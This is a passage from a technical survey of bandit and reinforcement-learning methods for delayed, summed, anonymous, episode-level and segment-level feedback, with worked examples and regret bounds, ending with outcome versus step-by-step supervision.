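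This approach needs some clicks that are old enough, or an assumption about the shape of the delay distribution. If every click is a day old and 6% have led to a purchase, the true rate could be 6% if all buyers buy on the first day, or 12% if half of them buy later. Collecting more clicks of the same age would not show which is true. Earlier studies of bandits in which the learner is never told that a reward is zero avoided this problem by assuming that the learner knows the delay distribution.

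## Late rewards that arrive summed and unlabelled

The queue method and most other methods for late rewards need labels that show which action earned each reward. In practice these labels are often missing. A company that advertises on radio, television and the web sees its total sales rise but can't tell which advert led to which sale. A doctor may not know which of several past treatments improved a patient's health.

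Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback*, give a bandit model of this problem. As with labelled feedback, the pull in round l generates a reward R_l, here between 0 and 1, and a delay τ_l. But at the end of round t the learner sees only one number,

Xₜ = the sum of R_l over all rounds l with l + τ_l = t.

The learner doesn't know how many rewards the sum contains. A sum of 0 could mean that no rewards arrived or that several rewards of 0 did. Regret counts every reward the learner's pulls generate, including those that arrive after the last round.

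Suppose arm A always gives 1, arm B always gives 0, and every reward arrives one round late. The table shows what the learner sees under two schedules.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating schedule | A | B | A | B |
| Observed sum | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Block schedule | A | A | B | B |
| Observed sum | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A learner that alternates between the arms and credits each sum to the current arm estimates that A gives 0 and B gives 1, when the reverse is true. Further alternation only increases its confidence in the wrong estimate. A better analysis of the same data would not help, because the sums would be the same if A gave 0, B gave 1 and no reward was late.

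With the block schedule, the learner can tell these two worlds apart, because without delay the sums in the second would be 0, 0, 1, 1. Whether the arms' values are identifiable therefore depends on the learner's schedule. Longer blocks also reduce the error from crediting each sum to the current arm. With two rounds per block, both arms average 0.5, but with ten rounds A averages 0.9 and B averages 0.1.

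### Playing one arm for a long time

Pike-Burke and colleagues build their algorithm, ODAF, on such blocks. It works in phases, with a tolerance ε that starts at 1/2:

1. The learner plays each remaining arm in one long block.
2. It averages all the sums it saw during each arm's blocks, in this phase and earlier ones.
3. It drops every arm whose average is more than ε below the highest.
4. It halves ε and plays one of the surviving arms for a "bridge period", ignoring what arrives. The simplest version of the algorithm omits this period.

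A block's total includes rewards from earlier pulls that arrive during the block and misses any of its own rewards that arrive later. The average number of outstanding rewards is again at most the mean delay E[τ], so these two errors each shift the expected total by at most E[τ], in opposite directions. After m phases and n pulls of an arm, the arm's average is therefore off by at most mE[τ]/n in expectation. If the mean delay is 50 and the third phase's tolerance ε is 1/8, keeping this error within half the tolerance takes 2,400 pulls.

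The learner thus needs a number of pulls of order

log(Tε²)/ε² + mE[τ]/ε

for each remaining arm by the end of phase m. The first term is the usual number of samples for telling apart two arms, and the second makes up for the spillover. An arm that is worse than the best by Δ survives until ε is about as small as Δ, which takes about log₂(1/Δ) phases. Each pull costs Δ, which cancels the 1/ε in the spillover term, so delay adds regret of order log(1/Δ) × E[τ] for that arm. For K arms, the worst-case regret is of order

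√(KT log K) + K E[τ] log T.

With labels, the delay term is K E[τ], so losing the labels multiplies it by only a factor of log T. Unlike the queue method, the algorithm for unlabelled rewards needs the mean delay, or an upper bound on it, as input. The proof also assumes that delays are independent of rewards and follow the same distribution for every arm.

If the learner also knows a maximum delay d, the factor of log T disappears, as long as d exceeds the mean delay by at most about √(T log K / K). Blocks longer than d rounds receive late rewards only from the arm played just before. Because that arm survived the last elimination, its average reward is probably close to the current arm's, so the rewards that spill into the block nearly replace those that spill out. The bridge period ensures that this also holds for the first block of a phase. The remaining error shrinks with ε, and over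 m phases it adds up to at most 2E[τ] instead of mE[τ]. For ten phases and a mean delay of 50, the bound is 100 instead of 500.

When delays have no maximum, knowing their variance is enough, but the variance then adds a term to the regret. Pike-Burke and colleagues compared their method, ODAF, with the queue method, which received labels, on two arms with average rewards of 0.5 and 0.6. Over 250,000 rounds, the ratio of the two methods' regrets settled at a constant, as the theory predicts, though ODAF's regret was higher. Knowing the variance helped when it was small. With exponentially distributed delays of mean 50, the variance is 2,500, and the blocks became so long that the version using the variance had only just dropped the worse arm by the end.

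### Losses that arrive in instalments

An action's effect may also arrive in parts. A user might click on a recommendation today and buy something next week, or spend a gambling site's free credit over several visits. In *Nonstochastic Bandits with Composite Anonymous Feedback* (Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues, 2021), an adversary chooses a loss between 0 and 1 for each action in each round and divides it into d + 1 parts, which arrive over the current round and the next d rounds. In each round the learner sees only the sum of the parts that arrive.

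Suppose d = 2 and the learner switches from action B to action A. Each play of B produces a loss of 1, which arrives as 0, 0.5 and 0.5 over three rounds, starting with the round in which B is played. Each play of A produces a loss of 0.6, which arrives as 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. In the first five rounds after the switch, the learner observes total losses of 1.3, 1.0, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. The first two totals are higher because they include parts of B's earlier losses, while the last three come entirely from A.

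In general, if a block has at least 2d + 1 rounds, its last d + 1 sums contain only the current action's losses. The learner adds these sums, divides by 2d + 1 and passes the result to an ordinary bandit algorithm as the action's loss. In the example, this is 1.8/5 = 0.36. Dividing by 2d + 1 keeps the result between 0 and 1 because the sums contain parts of the losses from at most 2d + 1 pulls, and each pull's total loss is at most 1.

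If the blocks were fixed, an adversary could put high losses in the early rounds of each block, which the learner ignores. The learner therefore ends each block at random, by flipping a biased coin every round and stopping when heads follows at least 2d tails. If heads comes up once in 2d + 1 flips on average, the average block is less than three times the minimum length. The underlying algorithm must also change its choice probabilities slowly, and Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that a suitable version of follow the regularised leader, a standard method, does so.

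The resulting regret is of order √((d + 1)KT), and no algorithm can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor. The table compares the bounds with and without labels, omitting constants.

| Who sets the rewards | Labelled | Summed and unlabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed distributions | √(KT log T) + K E[τ] | √(KT log K) + K E[τ], with a known maximum delay |
| Adversary, delay up to d | √((d + K)T) | √((d + 1)KT), also for losses in parts |

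With 10 actions, 10,000 rounds and a delay of 100, the expressions in the bottom row are about 1,050 and 3,180, so here the missing labels roughly triple the bound. They have a larger effect than with fixed distributions because the learner can never settle on one arm against an adversary, yet in this example it can finish at most 49 blocks. With fixed distributions, ODAF switches arms only about log T times, so spillover affects few blocks.

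Both approaches need to know something about the delay. *Adaptive Algorithms for Multi-armed Bandit with Composite and Anonymous Feedback* (Wang, Wang and Huang, 2020) removes this requirement by using blocks that keep growing, so they eventually become longer than any fixed period over which a reward is spread. When the reward distributions are fixed, the regret has the best possible order. When an adversary chooses the rewards, the regret over T rounds is of order T^(2/3), which for a million rounds is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for √T.

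### Sums for each state

An agent in an MDP can't use the block method, because it can repeat an action but can't stay in the same state. *Reinforcement Learning with Delayed, Composite, and Partially Anonymous Reward* (Mondal and Aggarwal, 2023) makes the problem easier by assuming that the agent sees a separate sum of rewards for each state. In the paper's example, the state is the product category that a customer searches for, and the action is the list of adverts that a website shows. The website later records how much the customer spent on computers but not which of several lists led to the purchase.

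Their algorithm, DUCRL2, extends UCRL2, an optimistic algorithm for immediate rewards. It divides time into epochs and follows a single deterministic policy in each, so that within an epoch it always takes the same action in a given state. An epoch works as follows:

1. For each state s and action a, the agent adds up the sums for s from all earlier epochs in which it took a there. It divides the total by N(s, a), the number of times it did so, to estimate the reward.
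2. It builds a set of MDPs that are consistent with its estimates, allowing each reward an extra error of d × E(s, a)/N(s, a). Here E(s, a) is the number of epochs in which the pair occurred, and d bounds the amount of reward outstanding at any time.
3. It finds the policy with the highest average reward in any of these MDPs and follows it.
4. The epoch ends once the agent has visited some pair as often during the epoch as in all earlier epochs together, or once if the pair was new.

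The extra error in step 2 again comes from reward that spills across epoch boundaries. At most d of reward spills into an epoch and at most d spills out, so each epoch's total for a state is off by at most d. If a pair occurred 1,000 times over eight epochs and d = 5, delay changes its estimated reward by at most 8 × 5/1,000 = 0.04.

The regret over T steps is of order

DS√(AT) + d(SA)³,

apart from logarithmic factors. S and A are the numbers of states and actions. D is the diameter of the MDP, the largest expected number of steps between any two states when the agent takes the best route.

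The delay term is additive because epochs cannot become long before the estimates become accurate. During an epoch, the agent visits a state-action pair at most about N(s, a) times, and the extra error adds a loss of at most d × E(s, a)/N(s, a) per visit. The loss for each pair in each epoch is therefore at most about d × E(s, a), which is no more than d × m, where m is the number of epochs. Summing over SA pairs and m epochs gives d × SA × m². Each epoch ends when some pair's visit count doubles, so m is at most SA × log₂(8T/(SA)), and the delay term therefore contains (SA)³ and a squared logarithm.

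Mondal and Aggarwal also give a lower bound of order √(DSAT) + d. Their upper bound has the right dependence on T and d, but it is much larger than the lower bound in its dependence on the size of the MDP. With 10 states, 4 actions, D = 10 and d = 5, the upper bound on expected regret, including its constants, exceeds T for more than the first five billion steps, so it guarantees nothing until then.

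The parameter d can be small even if parts of a reward keep arriving forever. If half of a reward arrives immediately, a quarter in the next round, an eighth in the one after, and so on, d = 2 is enough. But if the whole reward arrives after a random delay with no maximum, there may be no valid d even when the mean delay is finite. The assumption is therefore stricter than the one behind ODAF's basic bound. The agent also has to know d. Overestimating d increases the delay term proportionally, and the proof no longer guarantees that the average regret shrinks if the agent underestimates d.

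DUCRL2 fails if the agent sees only one sum for all states, because each epoch's total then mixes rewards from many state-action pairs. Learning is still possible in principle if each policy's long-run average reward doesn't depend on the starting state, because the agent could run each policy for a long stretch and compare the average sums. But treating policies as arms is again impractical because there are too many. Mondal and Aggarwal leave an efficient method for this case as an open problem.

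### Sums at regular intervals

The problem is easier if the agent knows which steps each sum covers. *Policy Control with Delayed, Aggregate, and Anonymous Feedback* (Junior, Magnússon and Hollmén, 2024) studies agents that see rewards only intermittently and in aggregate. If a sum arrives every three steps and covers exactly those steps, the agent can write an equation for each period, because it knows which states it visited and which actions it took there.

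Suppose one period contains action x twice and action y once, and the rewards sum to 5. Another contains x once and y twice, and the rewards sum to 4. Then 2x + y = 5 and x + 2y = 4, so the reward is 2 for x and 1 for y. If the rewards are noisy, the agent can use least squares to find the values that best fit all the equations. This works only if the mix of actions varies. An agent that always takes x twice and y once per period can learn that the total is 5, but not how much each action contributes. The total is enough to evaluate that policy, but to improve it, the agent must know whether to take x or y more often.

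Junior and colleagues tested four control methods. One estimates the true rewards by least squares. Two adapt Q-learning and SARSA, a related algorithm that updates its values using the action the agent actually takes next. The fourth uses options, which are courses of action lasting several steps. If a sum covers exactly one option, the agent can use it as that option's reward without splitting it.

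Three of the four methods produced policies nearly as good as those learned from every individual reward. This is consistent with the difficulty of fully anonymous arrivals in MDPs, because known intervals remove the spillover that makes sums of anonymous rewards hard to interpret.

### Large state spaces

The guarantees for ODAF and DUCRL2 apply to learners that keep a separate estimate for each arm or each state-action pair. In large problems, learners instead use function approximation, such as a neural network. Two recent results cover function approximation with delayed feedback, but both require that the learner can match the feedback to its source.

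Levy, Erez and colleagues (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Adversarial Contextual Bandits with General Function Approximation*, study bandits in which the learner sees a description of the situation before each choice and the individual losses arrive late. For a finite set of candidate policies Π, they prove regret of order √(KT log|Π|) + √(D log|Π|), where D here is the sum of all delays. *Posterior Sampling with Delayed Feedback for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2023) covers MDPs with many states, but there the learner receives a late but complete record of each episode's states, actions and rewards.

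Neither result covers summed, unlabelled arrivals, and DUCRL2's proof doesn't extend usefully to large state spaces because its delay term grows with the cube of the number of states. The assumption of a separate sum for each state also becomes much stronger there, because an agent that rarely revisits a state would receive almost every reward effectively labelled. The realistic version for large problems is a single sum for all states, which Mondal and Aggarwal left open even for small tabular problems.

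## One total for an episode or a segment

A total that arrives at the end of each episode and covers exactly that episode's rewards has none of the spillover that makes late, unlabelled sums hard to use. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020) study this case in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*. The learner sees every state it visits and every action it takes, but only the total of the rewards. Such feedback can be easier to give, as when a person scores a whole drive in an autonomous car instead of every decision the car makes. It can also be more reliable, because users who have to rate every step of an interface may lose patience and become more negative.

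### Recovering rewards from totals

Let d(s, a) be the number of times an episode contains action a in state s. The expected total for that episode is then

Σ d(s, a) r(s, a),

summed over all state-action pairs. As with sums that cover known intervals, each episode gives the learner one linear equation in the unknown rewards.

Suppose there are three state-action pairs, x, y and z, and each episode contains two of them. The totals are 3 for an episode with x and y, 5 for one with y and z, and 4 for one with x and z:

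x + y = 3, y + z = 5, x + z = 4.

Each reward appears in two of the equations, so the three rewards add up to (3 + 5 + 4)/2 = 6. Subtracting each total from 6 gives z = 3, x = 1 and y = 2, even though the learner saw only the totals.

Noise makes totals less informative than separate rewards. If each reward has independent noise of variance v, each total of two rewards has noise of variance 2v. The estimate x = (3 + 4 − 5)/2 then has variance 3 × 2v/4 = 1.5v. A learner that saw the separate rewards in the same three episodes would have two observations of x, whose average has variance 0.5v. Efroni and colleagues fit the noisy totals by least squares, with a small penalty for large reward estimates that makes the solution unique even when there are fewer equations than unknowns.

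Some individual rewards cannot be identified from episode totals, no matter how many episodes the learner sees. Suppose action p always leads to a state where q is the only possible action, and nothing else leads to that state. Every episode then contains p and q equally often, so the learner can infer only the sum of their rewards.

This ambiguity does no harm, because a policy's value is the average total of its episodes. Two reward functions that give the same total for every possible episode therefore give every policy the same value, and the learner can use either one. It would need to separate p from q only if the environment changed so that one could occur without the other. The learner still has to explore, because this argument doesn't cover pairs that it could separate but hasn't yet tried to.

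### Exploring when only totals are visible

If the learner knows the transition probabilities, it can calculate the expected number of times each policy visits each state-action pair. A policy's value is the sum of the rewards weighted by these expected counts, so the problem is a linear bandit in which each policy is an arm and its expected counts are the features. The learner then has to estimate only one reward per state-action pair, which is much easier than estimating each policy's value separately.

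An optimistic learner would give each policy a bonus for the uncertainty about its total and follow the policy with the highest sum of estimate and bonus. This uncertainty depends on the whole policy. Suppose the learner in the example has seen only episodes with x and y. It knows that x + y = 3 but neither reward separately, so it is certain about a policy that visits both and uncertain about one that visits x and z. No set of separate bonuses for x, y and z can represent this uncertainty correctly, so ordinary planning, which works backwards one step at a time, cannot find the policy with the highest sum. The search belongs to a class of problems that are NP-hard in general, so no known method solves all large cases in a reasonable time.

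Efroni and colleagues use Thompson sampling instead. Before each episode, the learner draws random rewards from a distribution centred on the least-squares estimate and follows the policy that would be best if these were the true rewards. Ordinary planning can find this policy because each draw is an ordinary reward function. Totals that the learner knows well change little from draw to draw. In the example, a draw that raises x by 2 also lowers y by about 2, so x + y stays near 3.

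If the transitions are also unknown, the learner estimates them and adds a bonus of about H/√n to each state-action pair it has visited n times, where H is the number of steps per episode. Errors in the estimated transitions don't distort the regression, because it uses the actual visit counts from each episode rather than the expected ones.

For N episodes, S states and A actions, the regret is of order

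S² A^(3/2) H^(3/2) √N,

apart from logarithmic factors and provided that SA is at least H. With separate rewards, the best possible order is H√(SAN). For 100 states, four actions and ten steps, the first expression is about 12,600 times the second. Part of the gap comes from the method. Efroni and colleagues attribute a factor of √(SA), or 20 here, to Thompson sampling. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, report that Zhang and colleagues (2025) have since proved a bound close to the best possible for this problem.

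Policy-gradient methods don't need regression, because they can make all the actions in an episode more or less likely according to its total reward. Efroni and colleagues point out that this fails when exploration is hard, since the number of episodes needed can grow exponentially with H.

### One yes-or-no label per episode

A robot's owner may find it easier to check whether the robot has folded the laundry than to give the attempt a score. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, study a learner that receives only a 1 for success or a 0 for failure after each episode. Each episode has a hidden score, which is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights. The probability of success is

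μ(score) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)),

which is 50% for a score of 0, 95% for 3 and 5% for −3. The learner's aim is to succeed as often as possible.

The best policy may then require memory of earlier parts of the episode, even if the score is a sum over steps. Suppose the first step adds 3 or −3 to the score with equal probability, and both outcomes lead to the same state. In that state, the agent can play safe and add nothing, or gamble and add 3 or −3 with equal probability.

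| Score so far | Success if it plays safe | Success if it gambles |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 75% |
| −3 | 5% | 25% |

An agent that remembers the first step does best to play safe after a good start and gamble after a bad one, a strategy that succeeds 60% of the time. An agent that sees only the current state succeeds 50% of the time whatever it does. Playing safe and gambling have the same expected score, so a learner maximising the expected total has no reason to prefer either.

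Chatterji and colleagues estimate the weights by logistic regression and add bonuses for uncertainty about the score and the transitions. Following the policy with the highest optimistic estimate of the success rate gives regret of order √N. Finding that policy may take too much computation, because the search includes every policy with a memory.

Their efficient version requires the score to be a sum over steps and the environment to be easy enough to explore. It first builds a mixture of exploratory policies, then follows that mixture in episode t with probability 1/t^(1/3), which falls to 1% by the millionth episode. The first million episodes include about 15,000 exploratory ones. The regret is of order N^(2/3).

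Both bounds also contain a factor √κ, where κ is the inverse of the smallest slope of the curve μ over the possible scores, so the bounds are larger when the curve is flatter. If scores can reach 10, κ is about 22,000. Almost every episode with a score near 10 succeeds, so the labels give very little information about which of two such episodes was better.

### Losses that change from episode to episode

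The regression combines totals from different episodes, which works only if the average rewards stay the same. In *Online Markov Decision Processes with Aggregate Bandit Feedback*, Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) let an adversary choose new losses for every episode and measure regret against the best fixed policy in hindsight.

The paper again treats the problem as a linear bandit, in which the learner chooses how often to visit each state and action. Since the learner has only estimates of the transition probabilities, its policy produces slightly different visit frequencies from the ones it chose. It is as if someone altered the choice before carrying it out, and the paper calls this problem a distorted linear bandit. The learner can't form unbiased estimates of the losses because it doesn't know exactly how likely it was to visit each state. The algorithm compensates by increasing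 its learning rate over time, which moves it faster towards better choices when the bias is large.

This gives regret of order √N with a polynomial-time algorithm. But Lancewicki and Mansour (2025) point out in *Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* that the factor in front of √N is very large. Their own method greatly reduces this factor by changing what the learner estimates.

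Policy optimisation, the approach behind Delayed OPPO, shifts probability towards actions with lower expected future loss, Q. A learner that sees separate losses can estimate Q by adding up the losses from the current step onwards. A total also includes the losses from earlier steps, and the learner can't subtract them. Lancewicki and Mansour therefore replace Q with the U-function:

U(s, a) at step h is the expected loss of the whole episode, given that the agent is in state s at step h and takes action a.

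U exceeds Q by the expected loss before step h. The earlier losses occur before the agent chooses its action, so this difference is the same for every action and cancels out when the learner compares actions in the same state. The argument requires a policy that depends only on the current state and step. If the policy also used the episode's history, the choice of action would contain information about the earlier losses.

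For example, suppose the agent loses 0.6 on average before it reaches a certain state. From there, action a leads to a loss of 0.2 and action b to a loss of 0.7. The Q-values are 0.2 and 0.7, and the U-values are 0.8 and 1.3. By either measure, b is worse by 0.5.

The learner can estimate U directly from totals. Suppose it reaches this state in half of all episodes and takes action a in 40% of those episodes, so the combination occurs with probability 0.2. Its estimate is the episode's total divided by 0.2 if the combination occurred, and 0 otherwise. On average this gives 0.2 × 0.8/0.2 = 0.8, the correct value. The algorithm adds a small number to the divisor so that rare combinations don't produce extreme estimates. It also gives the agent a bonus for reaching states that its current policy rarely visits, since the best policy may visit them often.

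The table compares the leading terms of the regret bounds, omitting logarithmic factors. The 2020 bound is from Efroni and colleagues, and Lancewicki and Mansour adapted it to rewards and transitions that can differ between steps. The last column assumes 100 states, four actions and ten steps.

| Year | Losses | Transitions | Regret | Factor in front of √N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Fixed distributions | Unknown | H^(7/2) S² A^(3/2) √N | 2.5 × 10⁸ |
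| 2021 | Adversary | Unknown | H⁵ S⁶ A^(5/2) √N | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| 2025 | Adversary | Unknown | H³ S √(AN) | 200,000 |
| 2025 | Adversary | Known | H² √(SAN) | 2,000 |
| Lower bound | Adversary | Known | H² √(SAN) | 2,000 |

With known transitions, the new algorithm is optimal up to logarithmic factors if SA is at least H². The best possible regret when the learner sees each loss separately is of order H√(SAN), so seeing only totals multiplies the regret by H. With unknown transitions, the upper and lower bounds still differ by a factor of H√S.

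In the environment used to prove the lower bound, the first step takes the agent at random to one of S states, where it stays for the rest of the episode. Each later step is a separate bandit problem with A arms, but the agent learns only the sum of the losses. An adversary can raise or lower the losses of all steps together, which can change the total by an amount of order H and hide the effect of any single choice. Over n episodes in one state, the regret is of order H²√(An). Each state receives about N/S episodes, so the total regret over S states is of order S × H²√(AN/S) = H²√(SAN).

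These algorithms guarantee only regret of order √N, even when the losses come from fixed distributions and a learner can often do much better. *Adapting to Stochastic and Adversarial Losses in Episodic MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (Ito, Jamieson and colleagues, 2025) gives the first algorithms for totals that do well whether the losses come from fixed distributions or an adversary, without being told which. With known transitions and fixed distributions, the regret is of order log(N)/Δ, summed over all inferior actions in all states, where Δ is the extra loss from taking that action. For a million episodes, log(N) is about 14, while √N is 1,000. Against an adversary, the regret has the same order as Lancewicki and Mansour's.

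The logarithmic bound requires a single best action in every state, and it is weak if another action is almost as good. When the transitions are unknown, the regret under fixed distributions is still logarithmic in N, but the bound contains high powers of S and A. The bound against an adversary, also with unknown transitions, is larger than Lancewicki and Mansour's by a factor of about √(A + H).

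### Hiding the visited states as well

Trajectory feedback is useful only because the learner knows which states it visited. Consider a combination lock with H steps and A actions per step. One action at each step is correct, any mistake moves the lock to a failed state for the rest of the episode, and the learner earns a reward only if it makes no mistakes. If the learner sees the states, it notices each mistake immediately and can find the correct sequence one step at a time, in at most about A × H attempts. If it sees only the total reward, it may have to try all A^H sequences. With four actions and ten steps, that is about a million attempts instead of 40.

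*Learning Markov Decision Processes under Fully Bandit Feedback* (Zhuo, Gupta and Nagarajan, 2026) shows that this exponential growth is unavoidable in general. The learner chooses a policy for each episode and sees only the total reward. In some environments, every learner has regret of order at least A^(H/2) √N, even with only two states at each step. For a problem the size of the lock example, A^(H/2) is 1,024.

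Their algorithm has regret of roughly (Ak)^H √N, where k is the number of states at each step. It starts with the last step, tries each action in one state while keeping the rest of the policy fixed, and compares the average totals. Only the action in that state can cause a difference, so the comparison works even though the learner cannot tell which episodes reached that state. The learner discards actions that look clearly worse and moves one step back. To reach a state, it takes random actions in the earlier steps, which can reduce the chance of getting there by a factor of A per step and is why the regret is exponential in H.

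The algorithm still does much better than treating each policy as a bandit arm, which would give regret of order A^(Hk/2) √N. With four actions, ten states per step and five steps, it reduces the factor multiplying √N from about 10¹⁵ to about 10⁸.

The regret is lower if the states have an order and the agent can never move to a higher one. For example, a seller with a few items meets buyers one at a time, and the stock never increases. The regret is then roughly (HA)^k √N, which is exponential in the number of stock levels rather than the number of buyers. Zhuo and colleagues tested this version on choosing a few items from a sequence of random offers. It performed about as well as UCB-VI, a standard algorithm that was given every state and reward.

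### Feedback after each segment

A designer may be able to ask for feedback several times per episode. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) divide each episode into m equal segments, with feedback after each one. With m = 1 this is trajectory feedback, and with m = H the learner gets feedback on every step. They find that more segments help a great deal if the feedback is a yes-or-no label, but hardly at all if it is the sum of the segment's rewards.

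In the binary version, the label for a segment is 1 with probability μ(the sum of the segment's rewards). Du and colleagues judge the learner by the underlying rewards, not by the number of 1s as Chatterji and colleagues do, so the best policy needs no memory and ordinary planning can find it. Their learner estimates the rewards by logistic regression and explores by Thompson sampling.

Long segments are a problem because large sums lie on the flat part of the curve. Suppose one policy earns 0.5 at each of 100 steps and another earns 0.4. Their episode totals are 50 and 40, and the label is almost always 1 for both. If the episode is split into 20 segments of five steps, the sums are 2.5 and 2, and the labels are 1 in 92% and 88% of cases, a difference the learner can detect after a few dozen episodes.

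If every reward lies between −r and r, the regret is at least of order

e^(Hr/(2m)) × √(SAmN)

for large N, except that the exponent in the theorem is very slightly smaller. The upper bound contains the same exponential factor but higher powers of S, A and H. The table shows how the lower bound depends on m when H = 100 and r = 0.5.

| Segments (m) | Steps per segment | e^(Hr/(2m)) | e^(Hr/(2m)) × √m |
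|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 7.2 × 10¹⁰ | 7.2 × 10¹⁰ |
| 5 | 20 | 148 | 332 |
| 10 | 10 | 12.2 | 38.5 |
| 20 | 5 | 3.5 | 15.6 |
| 50 | 2 | 1.6 | 11.7 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.3 | 12.8 |

Nearly all the improvement comes from the first few divisions of the episode. Once the segments are short, each label is close to a coin toss, and the factor √m cancels any further gain. In simulations with nine states, five actions and the same values of H and r, the regret over 30,000 episodes rose very steeply as m fell from 20 to 1.

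Sums have no flat region. If each of 100 rewards has independent noise of variance 1, their total has noise of variance 100. Splitting the episode into twenty equal segments gives sums with noise of variance 5 each, and adding them gives the same total with the same noise. More segments help the learner separate the rewards within an episode, but the learner needs only the totals to compare policies. In the three-pair example, seeing separate rewards would cut the variance of the estimate for x to a third, from 1.5v to 0.5v, but the variance for the total x + y only to half, from 2v to v.

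When the transitions are known, Du and colleagues prove a regret bound of order SA√(HN) for sums, whatever the number of segments, m. This is a factor of √H better than the corresponding bound of Efroni and colleagues, because the learner starts by following a mixture of policies chosen to reduce its largest uncertainty about the rewards. The lower bound, √(SAHN), also doesn't depend on m. But the two bounds differ by a factor of √(SA), which is 20 for 400 state-action pairs, so they don't rule out some benefit from more segments. In simulations with three states and five actions, regret stayed almost the same for small m and fell slightly for large m.

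Liu and colleagues close this gap for linear MDPs, in which each reward and transition probability is a weighted sum of d known features. With known transitions, their upper and lower bounds for sums are both of order d√(HN), apart from logarithmic factors. For binary labels, both bounds again contain the factor e^(Hr/(2m)). Their algorithms for unknown transitions show the same contrast between sums and binary labels.

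They also let the learner divide each episode into segments of different lengths after seeing its states and actions. The features affect the regret bound only through logarithmic factors, so cutting at informative places does little to improve it. The lengths matter much more, because the bound includes the sum of the curve's inverse slopes at each segment's largest possible score. With 100 steps, r = 0.5 and ten segments of ten steps each, the inverse slopes add up to about 1,500. If nine segments instead have five steps and the last has 55, the last one alone contributes almost 10¹². Equal segments therefore give the best bound, but unequal ones could still do better in environments where long segments have moderate scores.

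## Outcome supervision compared with step-by-step supervision

Regression on episode totals works well when the unknown rewards fit in a small table or are weighted sums of known features. In larger problems the learner has to fit a neural network or another general model that predicts the reward for any state and action. Language model researchers use "outcome supervision" to mean a single label for the whole episode and "process supervision" to mean a label for every step. Step labels take a lot of work because someone has to check each line of a solution, so it matters how much worse a learner does without them.

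### Realisability and coverage

Most of the theory concerns offline learning, in which the learner trains on a fixed set of episodes. Its guarantees depend on two conditions, realisability and coverage. Realisability means that the model can represent the true reward function. Coverage means that the policy that collected the data often visited the states and actions that good policies visit.

State-action coverage, written C here, is the largest ratio between how often a new policy takes an action in a state and how often the data policy did. Trajectory coverage is the same ratio for complete episodes. Suppose a task has ten steps with two possible actions each, the agent moves to the next step whichever action it takes, and the data policy chose at random. A new policy that always takes one particular action at each step takes it twice as often as the data policy did, so C = 2. But the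 data policy produced that full sequence of actions in only one of every 2¹⁰ = 1,024 episodes on average, so the trajectory ratio is 1,024.

With per-step rewards, C is usually the measure that matters, because the learner can estimate each reward separately. If the learner sees only each episode's total reward, we might expect the trajectory ratio to matter instead, which would make learning exponentially harder as episodes get longer.

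### Filling in step rewards from totals

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that this does not happen when the outcome is a sum. Their method splits the data in half. On one half, it fits the reward model whose predicted totals have the smallest squared error. It then uses the model to fill in the missing step rewards in the other half and passes the result to any offline algorithm that expects step rewards. If totals lie between 0 and 1, the error in the estimated value of any policy is of order

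H^(3/2) √(C log|R| / n),

where H is the number of steps, |R| the number of candidate reward functions and n the number of episodes. The bound contains C but not the trajectory ratio. It is still too loose to predict real sample sizes. For the ten-step task with 1,024 candidates, an error of 0.1 would take about 1.4 million episodes, even with constants left out.

A model can predict totals correctly even when its errors at single steps are large, because those errors can cancel out. The proof has to show that they also cancel under a new policy, which might otherwise collect only the positive errors. Suppose that actions a and b both lead to a state m, where the agent can take c or d. The data policy chooses between c and d without regard to how the agent reached m, so all four combinations appear in the data. If the model overestimates a by 0.1, it must underestimate both c and d by 0.1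 to get the totals right, so it must also overestimate b by 0.1. Every route to m has the same error and every continuation has the opposite one, so the errors cancel for any policy that passes through m.

The general argument works the same way. Given the current state, what happens before it is independent of what happens after it, so the variances of the errors before and after it add up. If the total error is always close to zero, the error accumulated on the way to a state s must be close to a constant, c(s). A step from s to s′ then has an error of about c(s′) − c(s), and these differences cancel over an episode. States where this fails must be rare in the data, and a new policy visits them at most C times as often. The expected squared total error under the new policy is therefore at most about H³C times its value under the data policy, ignoring logarithms. The mismatch between the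 policies multiplies the bound by C only once, rather than once per step.

The simplest version of the result requires the data to cover every policy the learner might choose. A variant that assumes the worst reward function consistent with the data requires it to cover only the best policy.

The result is less helpful for language models. If a model writes one token at a time and the state is the whole text so far, two different beginnings never lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that state-action coverage is then essentially as demanding as trajectory coverage. In the ten-step task, C would rise from 2 to 1,024 if the state recorded all earlier actions.

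### One extra factor of the horizon

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, work out the cost more precisely. Their algorithm, OPAC, repeatedly looks for rewards and values that fit the totals and are consistent with each other, but make the current policy look as bad as possible compared with the data policy. It then shifts the policy towards actions that still have high values. With step rewards between 0 and 1, OPAC comes within ε of the best policy after a number of episodes of order

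H⁴C/ε².

They also prove that some problems with C of at most 2 require on the order of H⁴/ε² episodes. The corresponding lower bound with per-step rewards is H³/ε², so they estimate that learning from outcome labels takes H times as many episodes, or ten times as many for a ten-step task.

A rough calculation shows where H⁴ comes from. Suppose the two actions at each step differ by Δ in average reward, and the label for an episode is either 0 or H, with the correct average. The label's standard deviation is about H/2, so telling the two actions apart takes on the order of H²/Δ² episodes. A learner that can't tell them apart chooses wrongly about half the time and loses HΔ/2 per episode. If this loss is ε, then Δ = 2ε/H, and the number of episodes needed is on the order of H⁴/ε².

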